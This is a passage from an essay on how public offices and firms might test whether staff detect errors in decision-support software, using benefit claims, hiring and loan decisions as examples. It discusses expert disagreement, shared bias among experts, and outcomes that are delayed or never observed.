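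The office could take its errors from real incidents. *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* based its test scenarios partly on reports about similar devices in an FDA database, covering 2021 to 2023. Successful appeals against benefit decisions could likewise supply errors, probably more realistic ones than a software company would invent. Public bodies would first have to record the cause of each successful appeal in a form that others can use.

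A test with 15 caseworkers would have the same limit as a test with 15 nurses. It could reveal that the screen hides the payslip, but even if nobody made an error, it would not prove that wrong refusals are rare. To show that, the office would need hundreds of judgements or a regular check of real decisions.

#### When experts disagree

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as the right answer. A wrist is either broken or not, even if specialists sometimes disagree about a faint line on an X-ray. But whether a claimant with chronic pain is fit for work depends partly on how one interprets the law, and who is "the best applicant" depends on what the employer values. The office can still test for factual errors, but before it tests other judgments, it has to find out how far experts agree on them.

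Suppose two experienced assessors independently decide 100 claims for incapacity benefit and agree on 80. It would make no sense to require caseworkers to match one assessor 95% of the time when the other manages only 80%. A caseworker who matches the first assessor in 78 cases does about as well as a second expert. The benefits office could use the 80 agreed cases to test whether caseworkers resist a wrong recommendation, and leave the other 20 out of the score.

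This solution removes the difficult cases, where caseworkers may rely most on the software. For those cases, the office could instead measure how much the software influences decisions, as the Austrian employment service could have done. If caseworkers grant 12 of the 20 disputed claims on their own but only 4 when the software recommends refusal, the software is strongly affecting the outcome, for better or worse.

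Agreement among experts can also reflect a shared prejudice. If three recruiters all prefer applicants from the same two universities, a panel of those recruiters will mark the software as correct when it ranks those applicants higher. Medical panels can share mistakes too, but a biopsy or the patient's later health can sometimes reveal them, whereas a rejected applicant rarely gets the chance to prove the panel wrong.

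#### When the answer comes late or never

Credit decisions seem easier to check because the lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays or defaults, though only for the loans it grants. This may take years, by which time the lender has probably changed its software and some of its staff.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. The software recommends refusing 300, and a loan officer confirms every refusal. Two years later, 35 of the 700 borrowers have defaulted. The bank can check whether the officer should have stopped some of those 35 loans. But it can't directly tell whether she should have overruled any of the 300 refusals, the decisions that matter most to applicants, because it doesn't know whether those people would have repaid. A missed fracture is easier to discover, because the bone is broken whatever the doctor decides and the patient is likely to come back in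 pain.

The bank could lend to a random 30 of the 300 and see how many repay. This would give it real evidence, though from a small sample. It would have to accept some losses and exclude people who clearly could not afford the repayments. Employers could similarly interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software had ranked low, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. An interview is cheaper than a loan or a job, but it produces another opinion about the applicant, not a record of how well they would have done the work.
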